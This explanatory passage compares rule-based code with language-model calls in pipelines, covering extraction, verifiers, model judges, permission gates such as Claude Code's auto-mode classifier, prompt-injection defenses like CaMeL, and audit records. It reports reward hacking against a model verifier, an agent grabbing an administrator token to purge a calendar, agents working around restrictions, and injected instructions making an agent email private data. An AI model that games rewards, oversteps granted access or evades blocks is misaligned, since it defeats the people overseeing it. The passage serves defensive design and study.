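Rules and a model can also share a step. In *Who labels best?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) extracted data from 2,923 reports on CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists had filled in a template with 14 fields, each with its own permitted values. Some then added remarks or changed the wording in a word processor.

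The rules accepted a field only if it exactly matched a permitted value and was consistent with the other fields. They rejected 769 of 40,922 entries, spread over 420 reports. In the combined version, a model read only the rejected fields.

| Method | F1 | Accuracy | Reports sent to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.81 | 98.5% | 0 |
| Best models alone | 0.98 | 99.4–99.5% | 2,923 |
| Rules, then a model for rejected fields (median of 22 models) | 0.99 | 99.8% | 420 |
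| Eight radiologists | 0.92 | 99.5% | 0 |

The combined version needed 85.6 percent fewer model calls than sending every report to a model. It also made the choice of model less important. The weakest of the 22 models scored 0.65 alone, well below the rules, but a poor model can add few errors when it handles only 2 percent of the fields.

The evidence for higher accuracy is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. Fink and colleagues treated every field that the rules accepted as correct, and two radiologists rechecked only the rejected ones. The combined version copies the accepted fields, so it could not be marked wrong on them, but a model working alone could. An audit of 400 accepted fields found no errors, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.75 percent. That is more than the 0.3 to 0.4 points separating the combined version from the best models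 alone.

This arrangement works because the rules have a closed list of answers, so a failure is easy to detect, and anything not on the list goes to the model. By contrast, a rule that takes the last amount on an invoice as the total returns a number for nearly every invoice, and nothing in a wrong one would trigger a model call. A builder can add a test, such as checking that the line items and tax add up to the total, and send the invoice to a model when they don't.

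The model needs a way to leave a field unresolved. The most common error remaining in the combined version was that the model chose a permitted value when the report was too ambiguous for the two radiologists to assign one.

### How many uses pay for the code

Code that a model writes once has a cost at the start and saves something at each use. Suppose it takes G tokens to generate, a direct model call uses r tokens each time, and the finished code still uses c tokens each time for bounded calls. After n uses, the direct method has used rn tokens and the code has used G + cn. The two are equal at

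n* = G / (r − c)

In the second experiment by Trooskens and colleagues, the task was to turn a request in ordinary language into a call to the right function with the right arguments. Generating code to do this took 9,600 tokens, and the finished code made no model calls. Calling the model directly took 552 tokens per request, so the two approaches break even after about 17 uses. After 1,000 uses, direct calls would have used 57 times as many tokens.

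If each use of the code still needed a 400-token model call, it would save only 152 tokens, and the break-even count would rise to 63. The invoice code does call a model, but the paper gives no token counts for it, so the break-even count of 17 doesn't apply to invoices.

The compiled code completed 384 of the 400 tasks (96 percent) with no model call at run time. The other 16 failed the comparison with known correct answers, so the system would not have deployed them. The code took 4.5 milliseconds per task, compared with about 2 seconds for a direct model call.

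The saving is real only if the same code runs at least 17 times. The paper describes the 16 failures as 4 percent of compilations, which suggests that the model wrote separate code for each of the 400 tasks. That would have taken about 3.8 million tokens, compared with 221,000 for answering each request once with a direct call. The 57-fold saving is therefore a projection that assumes each task comes up 1,000 times.

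Whether code is useful also depends on what changes between uses. If the details of "Book a table for four at seven on Friday" are built into the code, it helps only when someone repeats that exact request, and a stored copy of the first answer would do just as well. To handle "two of us, tomorrow night", the code would have to find the details in a new sentence, which is the kind of reading that regular expressions did badly on the invoices. Trooskens and colleagues measured reproducibility by repeating identical inputs, so a stored answer would also have earned their perfect score. The case for compiled code is strongest when the procedure stays the same and its inputs arrive in named fields, such as the date and number of guests on a booking form.

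Token counts leave out people's time. The paper estimates that a million direct calls a month would cost $22,000, including servers, and compiled code $555, but neither figure includes staff. If a developer earning $100 an hour spends two hours writing the specification and the correct answers for the tests, that $200 would pay for about 9,300 direct calls at roughly 2 cents each. A company with a million requests a month would recover the $200 within hours, but one with 200 requests a month would need almost four years.

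Reviewing the generated code also takes time. It averaged 23.8 on a standard measure of how many separate paths run through a function, compared with 8 for code that people write. A reviewer is still needed because the automatic security scan caught only 15 of 20 deliberately unsafe programs.

### What a model needs from a written procedure

A one-time conversion can also help when a model still carries out the step. Many agents use "skills", written instructions that the model looks up during a task. In *Skill-as-Pseudocode*, Li, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite a library of 500 skills in a more code-like form. Each rewritten procedure has a typed contract that lists its inputs, outputs and conditions, and action templates that give the exact commands with blanks for object names. Code checked each contract before adding it to the library.

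The test was a text game in which an agent does household tasks, such as putting a hot mug in a cabinet. The game accepts "move mug to cabinet" but not "put mug in cabinet", and it answers a wrong command only with "Nothing happens." Agents working from ordinary prose often guessed the wrong verb, looked up the same instructions again and still got it wrong. Li and colleagues then gave the agent different parts of the new format:

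| What the agent received | Games won out of 134 |
|---|---|
| Contracts, templates and rewritten instructions | 30 |
| The same without contracts | 25 |
| Original prose, cut to the same length | 18 |
| Original prose | 16 |
| Contracts without action templates | 13 |

The exact commands mattered most. Agents that had the commands but no contracts won 25 games, while agents that had contracts but no commands won 13, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Agents with only the contracts won three fewer games than agents with the prose, but that gap could easily be chance. A contract can specify that a procedure needs an object and a destination, but it doesn't supply the verb that the game accepts.

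The conversion cost about $1.30, which the token savings recovered after about 150 games. Even so, the agent, which ran on the old and small GPT-4o-mini, won only 20 percent of games with the full format over three rounds of testing. Because the commands have a fixed form, a builder could also have code assemble them and leave the model to choose only the action and the objects.

### Rules that a model writes from past cases

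If rules would take months of work, that is a strong reason to call a model instead, but a model can do much of that work. *CodeAD* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) used a model to write rules that detect faults in computer logs, the records that software keeps of its own activity. Large systems produce millions of log lines, so calling a model on each group of lines would be slow and expensive.

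The system picks five groups of log lines from normal operation and five similar groups from faults, and asks the model for a Python function that separates them. Code tests the function on those ten groups, returns any errors to the model to fix, and then tries the function on the rest of the training data. If the function matches too few cases, perhaps because it looks for one particular network address, the model has to make it more general. Finally, code discards any function that misclassifies even one validation case.

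| Method | F1, Blue Gene supercomputer | F1, Hadoop cluster | F1, Thunderbird supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple existing rules, better of two sets | 61.2 | 61.7 | 32.6 |
| AdaptiveLog, which uses language models at run time | 92.5 | 91.9 | 81.8 |
| Rules written by GPT-5 mini | 92.6 | 97.3 | 87.0 |

The model-written rules beat the run-time models by 3.6 points on average and took 3.2 percent of the time. Writing them cost about $4 for each set of logs. Many of the rules are simple keyword searches, which suggests that these faults leave fairly regular traces. The older rules found nearly every fault but raised so many false alarms that their F1 was low. The model-written rules raised few false alarms but missed 22.5 percent of the faults on Thunderbird.

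Testing and good examples mattered a lot. The F1 on Thunderbird fell from 87.0 to 30.4 without the repair step, and to 35.6 when the model saw examples of only one class. The method also needs past logs that people have labelled as normal or faulty, and the $4 doesn't include the cost of that labelling.

Predicting whether a company's founder will succeed is much harder, and the evidence for model-written rules there is weak. Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (*From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, 2026) used profiles of 4,500 founders, 9 percent of whom had succeeded. Each profile lists education, jobs and earlier company sales in named fields. GPT-5.2 wrote 30 short rules in each of two rounds. One rule, for example, checked whether the founder had attended a top-50 university and had sold a company before. A simple statistical model then weighted the rules that passed screening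 tests.

The abstract reports a precision of 37.5 percent for the rules and 30.0 percent for GPT-4o, which judged each founder directly. It also gives F0.5 scores, which count precision more heavily than recall, of 25.0 and 25.7. The formula is

F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

The paper reports a recall of 16.3 percent for both methods. With the rules' precision of 37.5 percent, that recall yields an F0.5 of 29.8, not the reported 25.0, which would require a recall of about 10.7 percent. If the reported recall is right, the rules clearly beat GPT-4o. If the reported F0.5 is right, the rules were more precise than GPT-4o but found fewer of the successful founders, and the two methods are about even.

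Mahesh and colleagues also screened and then scored the rules on the same 4,500 founders, which makes the rules look better than they would on new founders. The most impressive rule, about experience in computer security, applies to only about 17 founders, of whom about 10 succeeded. The paper's screening standard requires at least 45 founders.

Model-written rules can also correct another system. In *Patching the Blind Spots* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a team at eBay added rules on top of an existing fraud detector without changing it. The detector is a conventional statistical model built from decision trees. Language models read a summary of how it works and which signals it underweights, then proposed combinations of signals that might reveal fraud it misses. One rule checks for a certain type of buyer together with many failed payments to a single address in two weeks. Such failures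 can mean that somebody is testing stolen cards.

Code keeps a rule only if fraud is more common than average among the past transactions the rule matches. When a rule applies, it multiplies the odds implied by the detector's score by the rule's lift, which measures how much more common fraud is there. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1, so a rule with a lift of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 1 and the score to 0.75. The final score averages the results of many rule sets. The team can switch the rules off at any time.

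On an experimental detector, the rules found 2.26 percentage points more fraud at the same precision. Without the detector's score, they found about 25 points less than the detector. On a public benchmark they made almost no difference. Qu and colleagues did not compare them with rules from a conventional program that searches the data for suspicious combinations, so it isn't clear how much the language models contributed.

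### When the inputs change

Rules reflect the inputs their author had seen. They generally have to be adapted again whenever terminology or reporting practices change, as *Hybrid Lexical–Semantic AI Architecture for Automated Cancer Registry Coding* notes about pathology reports. *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* describes the same weakness when rules from one institution are used at another. The patterns for the Austrian diabetes notes might do much worse on notes from an app whose users write heart rates in several ways.

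The eBay study is one of the few tests over time. The team fitted the rules to data from February 2026 and replayed the next seven months of transactions through an older production detector, with and without the rules. At equal recall, precision was higher with the rules in every month, by 5.64 points overall and by 8.81 in September. The old detector may have been getting worse, so the September gain doesn't necessarily mean the rules stayed effective. Qu and colleagues do not disclose the detector's precision or recall, so readers can't separate any decline in the detector from the performance of the rules. The replay also can't show how criminals would respond, since the rules have never run on live payments.

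A change does less harm when it produces a visible failure. If a hospital adds a new permitted value to its CT template, the old rules reject it and the report goes to a model or a person. The log rules, by contrast, label any group of lines that matches no rule as normal, because faults are rare and false alarms are a burden. A new kind of fault may therefore pass without an alarm. A builder can limit this risk by counting the inputs that match no rule and having someone check a sample when the number rises.

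Frequent changes also give rules less time to repay their cost. If a supplier redesigns its invoices after every ten orders, code that needs 17 uses to break even never will. A model can write new rules for a few dollars, but someone first has to notice that the old ones have stopped working and label enough new examples to test the replacements.

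## Should code or another model check results and permit actions?

A model can make mistakes whether it runs inside a pipeline or writes the rules beforehand, so something has to decide which results to accept and which actions to allow. Code, a second model or a person can do this.

### Varying work and a fixed check

Mandl and colleagues propose letting a model's output vary as long as a fixed check decides which results count. Work starts from an accepted state, such as the current version of a program. Inside a bounded region, the model can take any route to a result. Everything it produces remains a draft until it passes a check at the exit, and the process continues only from results that pass. The team writes the check's conditions before the run, and the model cannot change them.

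The check considers only the properties that matter to later stages. Mandl and colleagues express this with a projection, π, a function that takes a result and returns only those properties. For a code change, they might be the test results, any new outside libraries and the files changed, but not variable names or comments. Two results y and y′ are equivalent if

π(y) = π(y′)

The check accepts a result y if π(y) meets every condition. Two results can both pass without being equivalent, for example if one changes two files and the other changes three. So passing the check doesn't mean that another run would give an equivalent result.

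In their example, a coding agent adds validation of IBANs (international bank account numbers) to a payment program. The program must reject an invalid IBAN with error code 422. A change must meet seven conditions:

- the acceptance tests for this requirement pass;
- all the older tests still pass;
- the change adds no outside library that is missing from an approved list;
- the program's public interface stays the same;
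- a scan of the code finds no new problem of medium or higher severity;
- the change affects only files in the payments folder;
- the acceptance tests themselves are unchanged.

The agent has no write access to the tests or the approved list, because it could otherwise pass the check by editing them.

Mandl and colleagues describe three runs. In the first, the agent writes the validation itself and meets all seven conditions. In the second, the agent uses an unapproved library, and the check rejects the change even though the code may work. In the third, the agent structures the code differently from the first run, but the change passes and has the same relevant properties, so the first and third results are equivalent.

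But suppose neither the requirement nor the tests mention lowercase letters. One accepted version might let a customer type an IBAN in lowercase, while another rejects it. The projection would treat the two versions as equivalent, although the customer would notice the difference. The check covers only the properties somebody has listed, so somebody has to spot the gap before the team can add a test for it.

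The approach also requires that drafts have no outside effects. A team can throw away a rejected code change, but it can't take back an email. Mandl and colleagues therefore sort steps by how easy the result is to check and whether the effect is reversible:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Give the model a wide region and accept results automatically | Accept results, then review them or a sample of them |
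| Irreversible | Keep the region narrow and check strictly before the action takes effect | Have a person approve, or run no model at this step |

The Gmail pipeline, in which a person sends the replies, belongs in the bottom right because code can't easily judge whether a reply is right for the customer.

Mandl and colleagues have not tested their proposal and offer no general method for choosing the properties. The proposal takes the least work where a team already has good tests, as many software teams do. Other teams have to build the check, and its value depends on how often it is wrong.

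### When rules reject correct work

A check in code gives the same result every time for the same input, but it can only apply the rules somebody wrote. Some of the clearest measurements of the resulting errors come from research on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a verifier rewards the correct answers.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based verifiers that compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer. More than 99 percent of the answers they accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86 percent of the right answers. On a set of general science questions, one verifier accepted just 47 percent of the right answers. Such rules can fail to match 180 minutes with 3 hours, or 90° with 0.5π. GPT-4o decided which answers were right, and its labels closely matched those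 of two people on a sample of 1,000.

A model can recognise more of these equivalent forms. The researchers applied the rules first and sent only the rejected answers to a small model, the same order that worked for the CT reports. A model trained with this combination averaged 57.3 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 percent for one trained with rules alone.

They then trained the small model to verify answers. On the answers that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49 to 62 percent and its precision from 68 to 73 percent. But it was a worse verifier to train against. After about 450 rounds, the model in training was earning rewards for answering with a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, and its rewards rose while its true accuracy fell. Even its best version, from before the collapse, scored only 55.6 percent.

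The verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers therefore didn't predict how often it would wrongly accept answers selected to pass. A pipeline that retries until a gate accepts something also selects for answers that pass, though much more weakly, because each retry is another chance to produce an answer that the gate wrongly accepts. This is a reason to limit retries even when they use few resources.

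Larger verifiers were not always harder to fool. Huang and colleagues tested 13 kinds of trick answer, which on average fooled Qwen2.5-72B 1.2 percent of the time and a version of the same size specialised for mathematics 12.0 percent of the time. Verifiers that return only a verdict were generally harder to fool than those that write out their reasoning first, possibly because a trick answer can steer the reasoning.

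Other checks in code also miss bugs and raise false alarms. In *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025), static analysis, which scans a program without running it, caught 76 percent of bugs but also flagged half of the sound programs. It flagged some for lacking error handling they didn't need and others for importing a standard Python module. Looser settings cut the false-alarm rate to 20 percent but reduced the share of bugs caught to 42 percent. A method that ran tests had a false-alarm rate of 8.6 percent. The study was small, with only 14 false alarms to analyse.

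Tests can encode the wrong requirement too. *AuraForge* (2026) examined 179 wrong verdicts by suites of security tests. Of the 136 from human-written suites, 106 rejected secure code, sometimes because a test demanded a feature unrelated to security. Of the 43 from automatically generated suites, 25 passed insecure code. These counts aren't error rates, because they exclude correct verdicts.

### How accurate are model judges?

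A model judge reads an output and decides whether it meets a requirement stated in ordinary language. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 such decisions labelled by human annotators. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of met and unmet requirements that a judge identifies correctly. On research reports, the best model scored 94.7 percent and people scored 94.5 percent against the same final labels. On records of coding agents, a different model was best with 89.4 percent, and people scored 90.5 percent.

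The best judges were therefore about as accurate as people, at least after the researchers had removed vague requirements. But that may not be accurate enough for a gate. Suppose a judge is right 90 percent of the time on both good and bad outputs, and 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad. The judge catches 90 of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 90 of the 900 good ones. The share of bad outputs among those it accepts falls from 10 percent to 1.2 percent, but half of its rejections are mistakes. Somebody has to review the rejections, or the pipeline has to redo work that was already right.

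How a builder uses the judge also affects its accuracy. When Peng and colleagues put four or five requirements about a coding record into one call, every model they tested became less accurate, often by more than ten points. Taking the majority of several verdicts helped, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. More votes reduce random variation but can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

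Some of the disagreement between judges and people is random. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), two runs of the same judge disagreed on 3.3 percent of 941 decisions, about as often as either run disagreed with a person. Different models tend to make different mistakes. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the errors of three leading judges overlapped by an average of only 16 percent on research reports and 21 percent on coding records. A second judge from another company is therefore likely to catch more errors than a second run of the same judge.

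The choice of judge can change the result. In *EJAI* (2026), which describes an AI system for public debate about data centres, GPT-4o flagged 3.8 percent of 185 claims as unsupported, GPT-6 Astra flagged 13.5 percent, and human raters flagged 9.5 percent. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-6 Astra would more than triple the number of reported failures, even though the work hadn't changed.

Model judges can also be too strict, like the mathematics rules. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model judge's verdicts on legal answers with those of people who had the official answers. Based on its figures, the judge rejected 15 percent of the answers that people considered correct and passed 3 percent of those they considered wrong. The judge tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but left out detail.

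Two other findings matter for pipelines, where a judge usually reads another model's text and may have to follow a long log. In *BenGER* (2026), on German law, a judge's correctness scores had a correlation of 0.76 with experts' scores on solutions written by people, but only 0.62 on solutions written by models. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that judges agreed well with people on narrow questions about a coding agent, such as whether it had exhausted its resources, but had more trouble deciding whether it had followed its instructions throughout a long log. Judges may therefore be most reliable on questions that code could often answer from the same log.

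### Which rules can code check?

The obvious compromise is to have code check the rules it can and leave the rest to a judge. Code can check that "logs are retained for twenty-four months" but not that "the disclosure is adequate". This approach requires sorting the rules, and *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether a model can do that.

Rhodes asked four models to sort 832 conditions from six sources into those that code could check and those that needed judgement. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was at least 0.92 on clear cases but only 0.20 to 0.50 on the EU AI Act and guidance from a US financial regulator. On the rules of a deployed credit agent, the models erred in the same direction, by classifying conditions that needed judgement as checkable by code. GPT-4o did this for 71 percent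 of such conditions and Claude Opus for 29 percent. These percentages are rough because they rest on 24 conditions from one agent. The models were not the newest, but a more recent reasoning model did worse, at 92 percent.

A pipeline wastes a model call if it uses a model to check a rule that code could check. Using code for a rule that needs judgement is more dangerous, because the pipeline may certify that an action complied when nothing assessed whether it did.

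One rule forbids the agent from setting a field called `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's explicit consent. The agent writes that field, so a check that reads it would only confirm the agent's own claim. Rhodes therefore allows automatic checks only on fields that the agent cannot write. Mandl and colleagues protect their acceptance tests for the same reason.

Rhodes also built a procedure that writes a check for each rule and tests the check's behavior before admitting the rule. Of the rules it admitted, 85.0 percent were checkable by code, compared with 82.9 percent when the only requirement was that the four models agree. It replaced only half as many judge calls. The small gain supports his conclusion that a team should decide in advance which rules code should check, which is practical for a pipeline with a few dozen rules but much harder for a company subject to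 thousands.

### Permission to act

Checking a result afterwards is too late if the action can't be undone. A builder can forbid such an action in the model's instructions or have code block it.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared written rules with a gate in code for four coding agents. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps, all from the same agent. In one of those steps, the agent tried to purge a calendar with every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate refused it seven times. Without the gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs with a neutral instruction file and in none of 30 runs with the study's other instructions. There were too few violations to reach a verdict under the study's preset test.

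Builders have several ways to control actions:

- An allowlist names the tools or commands that can run without asking.
- A hook is code that runs before each tool call and can allow, change or refuse it.
- A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach.
- A person can approve each action.
- A classifier, here a model that labels actions as safe or dangerous, can approve them instead.

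Products combine these controls differently. According to Mandl and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex has one setting for what the sandbox can reach and another for when to ask a person. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on a separate copy of the code and cannot merge its own changes. Hooks, people and classifiers can stop a harmful action only if they recognise it. A sandbox without network access blocks harmful uploads even when nothing recognises them as harmful, but it also blocks legitimate ones.

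Allowlists can also permit more than they appear to. A rule that allows any Python command allows nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data. Claude Code does not apply such rules in "auto mode", in which a classifier approves actions in place of the user.

Human approval may be less safe than it seems, because people approve almost everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. A study for the company gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one of each tester's permission prompts with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

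Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because the code wasn't theirs. Even so, this kind of review adds little. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. People may pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of single actions, although many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety.

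Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the classifier works. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo, run without its approval. For every other action, the classifier first makes a quick decision that errs toward blocking, and if it flags the action, it reasons through the case. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it directly.

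| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick decision, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second step removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17 percent comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Code could require confirmation for every command like that, but this would also interrupt users who did intend it.

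A test built around such ambiguity found many more misses. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account of the test, reports that auto mode let through 115 of 142 risky actions, or 81 percent, and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. Of the 253 actions, 93 never reached the classifier. It missed 70 percent of the risky actions that did. The scenarios varied in how precisely the user had specified the task, so they targeted the classifier's known weakness and don't represent ordinary use. They do show that a classifier's error rate depends heavily on the cases it is given.

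Anthropic has since added "hard denies", categories of action that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. But a model decides whether an action belongs to one of these categories, so a hard deny is less certain to work than blocking the network connection. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

When an action is refused in auto mode, Claude usually looks for another way to do the task, and a person takes over after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. This keeps long jobs going, but Claude may try to get around the block. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when Claude took unintended actions on real websites, it had in most cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter classifier that the company now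 has for its own model tests. If a model tries to escape the test environment, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

Agents also read emails, web pages and documents from strangers, and any of these can contain text that looks like an instruction. Prompt injection is an attack that uses such text to make a model do something its user didn't ask for. A filter or classifier can catch many of these attacks but can still miss some.

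Another approach is to choose the actions before the model reads anything untrusted. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The assistant first plans two steps, reading the calendar and emailing John Doe, and software then carries out only those steps. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

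Stricter designs also limit what passes between steps. For example, when an agent collects this month's invoices for an email, a separate model call can read each file and return only true or false. A malicious file can still be included among the invoices, but it can't pass instructions to the step that sends the email.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends this idea to more complicated requests. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it. Software then runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that this software labels each value and applies security policies when the program calls a tool. A policy could stop private data from going to a recipient who isn't allowed to read it.

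The drawback is that the first model has to plan without seeing any results. It needs the exact format of a tool's output to write code that reads it, and it can't change the plan when a result is unexpected. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on tasks that several agents shared. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

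They also found a gap in CaMeL's protection. A protected agent treats its user's request as trusted, but in a team, the "user" may be another agent. In one test, a coordinating agent copied a summary of untrusted data into its request to a second agent, which then followed an instruction hidden in the summary and emailed private data to an outsider. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, passes untrusted data separately from the request, so the planning model never sees it. This lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average.

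The table shows how often attacks succeeded in a separate test with 949 attempts per model in each version:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The protection made a large difference for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. A test that Anthropic commissioned gave a similar result. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode or other added safeguards. A builder using the newest models may therefore give up a good deal of usefulness to stop attacks that would rarely have worked. However, these tests used fixed sets of attacks,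 and an attacker who keeps adapting may do better. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large test with adaptive attackers in which some attacks succeeded against every leading model.

Planning in advance is harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the plan must allow for many possible screens. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote the whole plan in advance, with about 40 branches for cases such as a cookie notice covering the page. The system kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also draw a fake cookie notice so that the agent took a branch already in the plan and clicked on an advertisement. The plan limited which actions were possible, but the untrusted screen still influenced which one the agent took.

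*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states the limit more formally. When the plan is a fixed sequence, injected text can't add a tool call, but it can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. If the plan branches on an answer, the choice of branch can also reveal private information, even when the system labels all its data.

A pipeline whose steps are already in code gets the same protection without a planning model. A malicious message to the Gmail pipeline can't make it send anything, because no step sends email. The message can still cause the pipeline to choose the wrong category or change the wording of the draft, and the person who reads the draft has to notice these errors.

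## What has to be recorded so that a decision can be audited?

Gates and reviewers let some errors through, so a company may have to account for a decision months after its pipeline made it. Suppose an auditor examines the drug approval in which the model attributed the mother's diabetes to the patient. The auditor may ask what happened, why the pipeline accepted that result, and whether it would produce the same result again from the same chart.

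### Three questions about one approval

To audit the coverage rule's decision, the auditor needs only the four fields and the version of the code. Running that version on those fields shows which line approved the patient. But the pipeline's log omits the fields, so the auditor can't tell from it whether the approval was based on diabetes or on BMI and step therapy.

Rerunning the model call that read the chart may give a different reading from the one that decided the case. Unless the pipeline stored the original output, nobody can establish that the model returned "true".

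| Question | Coverage rule in code | Model call that reads the chart |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Rerun the same version on the same fields | Read the stored prompt, chart text and output |
| Why did the pipeline accept the result? | The line that ran gives the reason | Stored check results show why it passed, but not why the model returned it |
| Would it happen again? | Yes, with the same fields and version | Repeated calls give an estimate |

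If 20 new calls with the same chart, prompt and model version all return "true", the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the model currently returns it at least 86 percent of the time. The rate may have been different on the day of the decision, because the provider can change its hardware or software. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the auditor can't make this estimate.

The auditor can also delete the sentence about the mother and make another 20 calls. If the model now returns "false" every time, that sentence very probably caused the misreading. This test needs the original chart and a model that is still available, so it's best to run it soon after a complaint.

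### The run record

Mandl and colleagues propose a record that links each accepted result to the run that produced it. Its core is

R = (s⁻, τ, g, s⁺)

where s⁻ is the starting state, τ the steps taken, g the check results and s⁺ the accepted state. The record also includes the conditions for acceptance and the set-up of the task. For the drug approval, it might contain the following:

| Part of the record | Drug approval |
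|---|---|
| Starting state | The chart text and the version of the pipeline's code |
| Steps taken | The model call, the four fields it returned, and each later step in code |
| Check results | Output matches the schema; A1C of 5.4 is within range |
| Accepted state | Approval because of type 2 diabetes |
| Conditions for acceptance | The schema and the A1C range of 3 to 20 |
| Prompt | The full text sent to the model |
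| Model version | The dated version, not only the product name |
| Settings | Temperature and any other values sent |
| Tools and permissions | None, because this call only reads text |

With this record, an auditor could compare the chart with the diagnosis field and find the mistake within minutes. The record only has to show what the pipeline relied on and why the result met the conditions. Mandl and colleagues don't require anyone to reproduce the model's output token by token.

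The recorded settings should come from the request that reached the provider. A bug in Agno dropped a temperature of zero from the request, so a record copied from the builder's configuration would have been wrong. The code that runs the pipeline should also write the record. Mandl and colleagues want evidence that someone can generate or check without relying on the model, such as test results or a list of changed files, instead of the model's description of its work.

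If a second model checked the result, the record must also include that model's prompt, version and verdict, because the reason for acceptance is then a model output that could differ on another run.

Rejected attempts are also worth keeping because they can help show which accepted results are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a gate that catches 80 percent of wrong outputs is added to the earlier mixture of easy inputs (99 percent right) and hard ones (80 percent right). If each retry is independent for a given input, 2.3 percent of the results accepted on the first attempt are wrong, and 4.5 percent of those accepted on the second. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with the results that needed a retry.

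Storage is rarely a problem for short calls. A million requests of 552 tokens each, the length of a direct call in one experiment by Trooskens and colleagues, come to about 2 gigabytes of text. The bigger problem is that the record contains entire medical charts. A company can keep each chart in a restricted store and put only a reference to it in the record, but it must then make sure nobody changes or deletes the chart while the record is still needed.

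### Replaying a run

Some orchestration software already keeps much of this information so that a long job can survive a crash. This is called durable execution. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK* explains how one widely used system does it. Temporal calls the orchestration code a Workflow and a step that does outside work, such as calling a model or charging a card, an Activity. Recovery goes as follows:

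1. The Workflow code runs and issues commands, such as a request to run an Activity. The service stores the resulting events, including each Activity's result, in a history.
2. The machine running the code crashes. When it has not responded for a set time, 10 seconds by default, the service schedules the work again.
3. A machine runs the Workflow code from the beginning with the original input. The system compares each command with the history instead of carrying it out, and gives the code the stored result of every Activity that had finished.
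4. Once the code passes the end of the history, its commands take effect again.

In the drug pipeline, the model call would be an Activity. During a replay, the code would receive the four stored fields and rerun the range check and the coverage rule, but the model would not run. Mistral AI's *Events* describes the same method in the company's workflow product, where the history is an append-only log, so new entries never change earlier ones.

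According to Temporal's *Workflow Determinism*, replay requires deterministic Workflow code, meaning code that produces the same sequence of commands whenever it receives the same history. A model can still choose the next step if its choice is stored as the result of an Activity. During replay, the loop reads back each choice the model made, so a builder can replay an agent's run as well as a fixed pipeline's.

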